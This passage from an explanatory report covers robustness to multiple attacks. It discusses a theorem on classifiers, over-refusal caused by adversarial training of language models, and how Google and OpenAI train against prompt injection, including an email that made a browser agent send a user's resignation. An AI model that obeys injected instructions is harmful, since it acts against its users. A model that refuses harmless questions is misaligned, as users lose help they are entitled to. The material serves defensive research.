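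### The cost of resisting several attacks at once

Tramèr and Boneh (2019) proved in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* that a single defender sometimes cannot resist two attacks, even if separate defenders could resist one each. Their proof uses an artificial task with two classes, +1 and −1. Every input has one strong feature, which usually equals the class, and many weak features, which are each only slightly correlated with it.

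Suppose there are 10,000 weak features, each averaging 0.02 for class +1 and −0.02 for class −1, with a standard deviation of 1. Their sum averages 200 or −200, so its sign gives the right class about 98% of the time. The first attacker may change every feature by up to 0.04, which is enough to reverse the average of every weak feature but not to reverse the strong feature. The second attacker may change the features by a total of up to 2, which is enough to reverse the strong feature but hardly changes the sum of the weak ones.

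A defender that relies on the strong feature resists the first attacker, and one that relies on the weak features resists the second, but no defender resists both. When the first attacker alters an input from class +1, the strong feature still points to +1 but the weak ones now point to −1. When the second attacker alters an input from class −1, the result looks the same. The defender cannot tell the two cases apart, so any answer is wrong for one of them. Its average error under the two attacks is therefore at least 50%, no better than if it ignored the input.

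Training against several attacks works better on real images. On CIFAR-10, a network trained against small changes to every pixel kept 71.0% accuracy under that attack, and one trained against larger changes to fewer pixels kept 66.2% under its own. A network that matched both results could score at most 66.2% when the attacker picks the more damaging attack for each image. Under that test, training on the average of the two attacks gave 59.4%, training on the more damaging one for each image gave 61.1%, and training only against small changes gave 16.4%.

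Part of this drop in performance may come from the training method rather than from a conflict between the attacks. Tramèr and Boneh also trained networks against a combination of pixel changes and rotations. Rotating a picture leaves black areas at its edges, so a network could easily detect rotations and classify rotated pictures differently, but their networks never learned to do this.

Attackers can also combine attacks. On handwritten digits, a network trained against pixel changes and rotations kept 83.8% accuracy when the attacker had to choose one of the two for each image. When the attacker could combine weaker versions of both, accuracy fell to 62.6%. A text attacker could similarly attach an unreadable string to a persuasive story. MixAT trains on a similar combination by rewording requests and then altering their embeddings.

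Language models, unlike these classifiers, can refuse, so the downside of training against several attackers is often over-refusal. Adding GCG to MixAT's training made Zephyr over-refuse, and WARDEN sometimes had the same effect. Llama 3 8B trained with one version of WARDEN withstood every attack in the test but answered only 65% of 40 simple harmless questions, compared with 100% before the reweighting. On Zephyr, adding WARDEN to CAPO roughly halved both the attack success rate and the share of harmless questions that the model answered.

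Although attack types can conflict, training against one can also help against another. AdvGame trained only on readable prompts, yet it cut GCG's success rate against Qwen by more than half. This result is more encouraging than the theorem, which covers a task designed so that the two attacks exploit separate weaknesses.

### How Google and OpenAI update their attackers

People at Google DeepMind found the first successful injections against Gemini by hand, but they could not keep up with new versions. Shi and colleagues then automated the process. For Gemini 2.5, they generated varied conversations in which the model used tools, and used their three attack algorithms to find successful injections. A language model expanded these injections into thousands of variants in different styles.

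To get examples of good behavior for training, the researchers added a warning about private data to the prompt, collected Gemini's replies, and used a classifier to remove any that obeyed the injection. They trained Gemini on the remaining replies and with reinforcement learning. Gemini 2.5 Flash still matched other leading models on a public chat leaderboard, although such a ranking would not necessarily show whether a model had become too suspicious of legitimate emails.

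Google does not rely on this training alone. Adding the warning to Gemini 2.5's prompt cut TAP's success rate in the calendar test from 94.6% to 6.2%. The warning also worked fairly well on Gemini 2.0, where TAP succeeded 10.8% of the time. But the warning forbids the model to reveal private information, which some users will want it to share. Shi and colleagues also suspect that the warning would work less well against multi-step attacks.

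OpenAI trains an attacker against its Atlas browser agent, and also watches for techniques that outsiders use and adds them to the same process. The trained attacker found strategies that had not appeared in OpenAI's human red teaming or in outside reports. In one example, an email made the agent send the user's resignation to the chief executive when the user had asked for an out-of-office reply. OpenAI used these attacks to train a new version of the agent and to improve its monitoring, but its account includes no success rates from before or after.

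OpenAI trained GPT-5.6, which has three versions called Sol, Terra and Luna, against GPT-Red. OpenAI reports that, on its hardest test of direct prompt injection, Sol failed one sixth as often as the company's best model from four months earlier, which The Hacker News (2026) identifies as GPT-5.5. Attacks hidden in content that agents read remain harder to stop. According to TechRepublic, figures that OpenAI added in August 2026 show that these attacks succeeded on average 3.77% of the time against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna.

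The UK AI Security Institute, which tests AI models for the British government, sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. They included universal jailbreaks, which work on many requests and were found both by hand and automatically. OpenAI used the same jailbreaks to improve its monitoring system and to measure the improvement. The test therefore measured whether OpenAI had fixed the known problems, but not how well the system handles held-out attacks.

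Keeping an attack out of training to preserve it as a test can leave users exposed to it. Developers would avoid most of this problem by testing the current model against each new family of attacks before training on that family. Each family would then serve once as a held-out attacker, and the results would show over time whether new attacks were succeeding less often before the model had trained on them.
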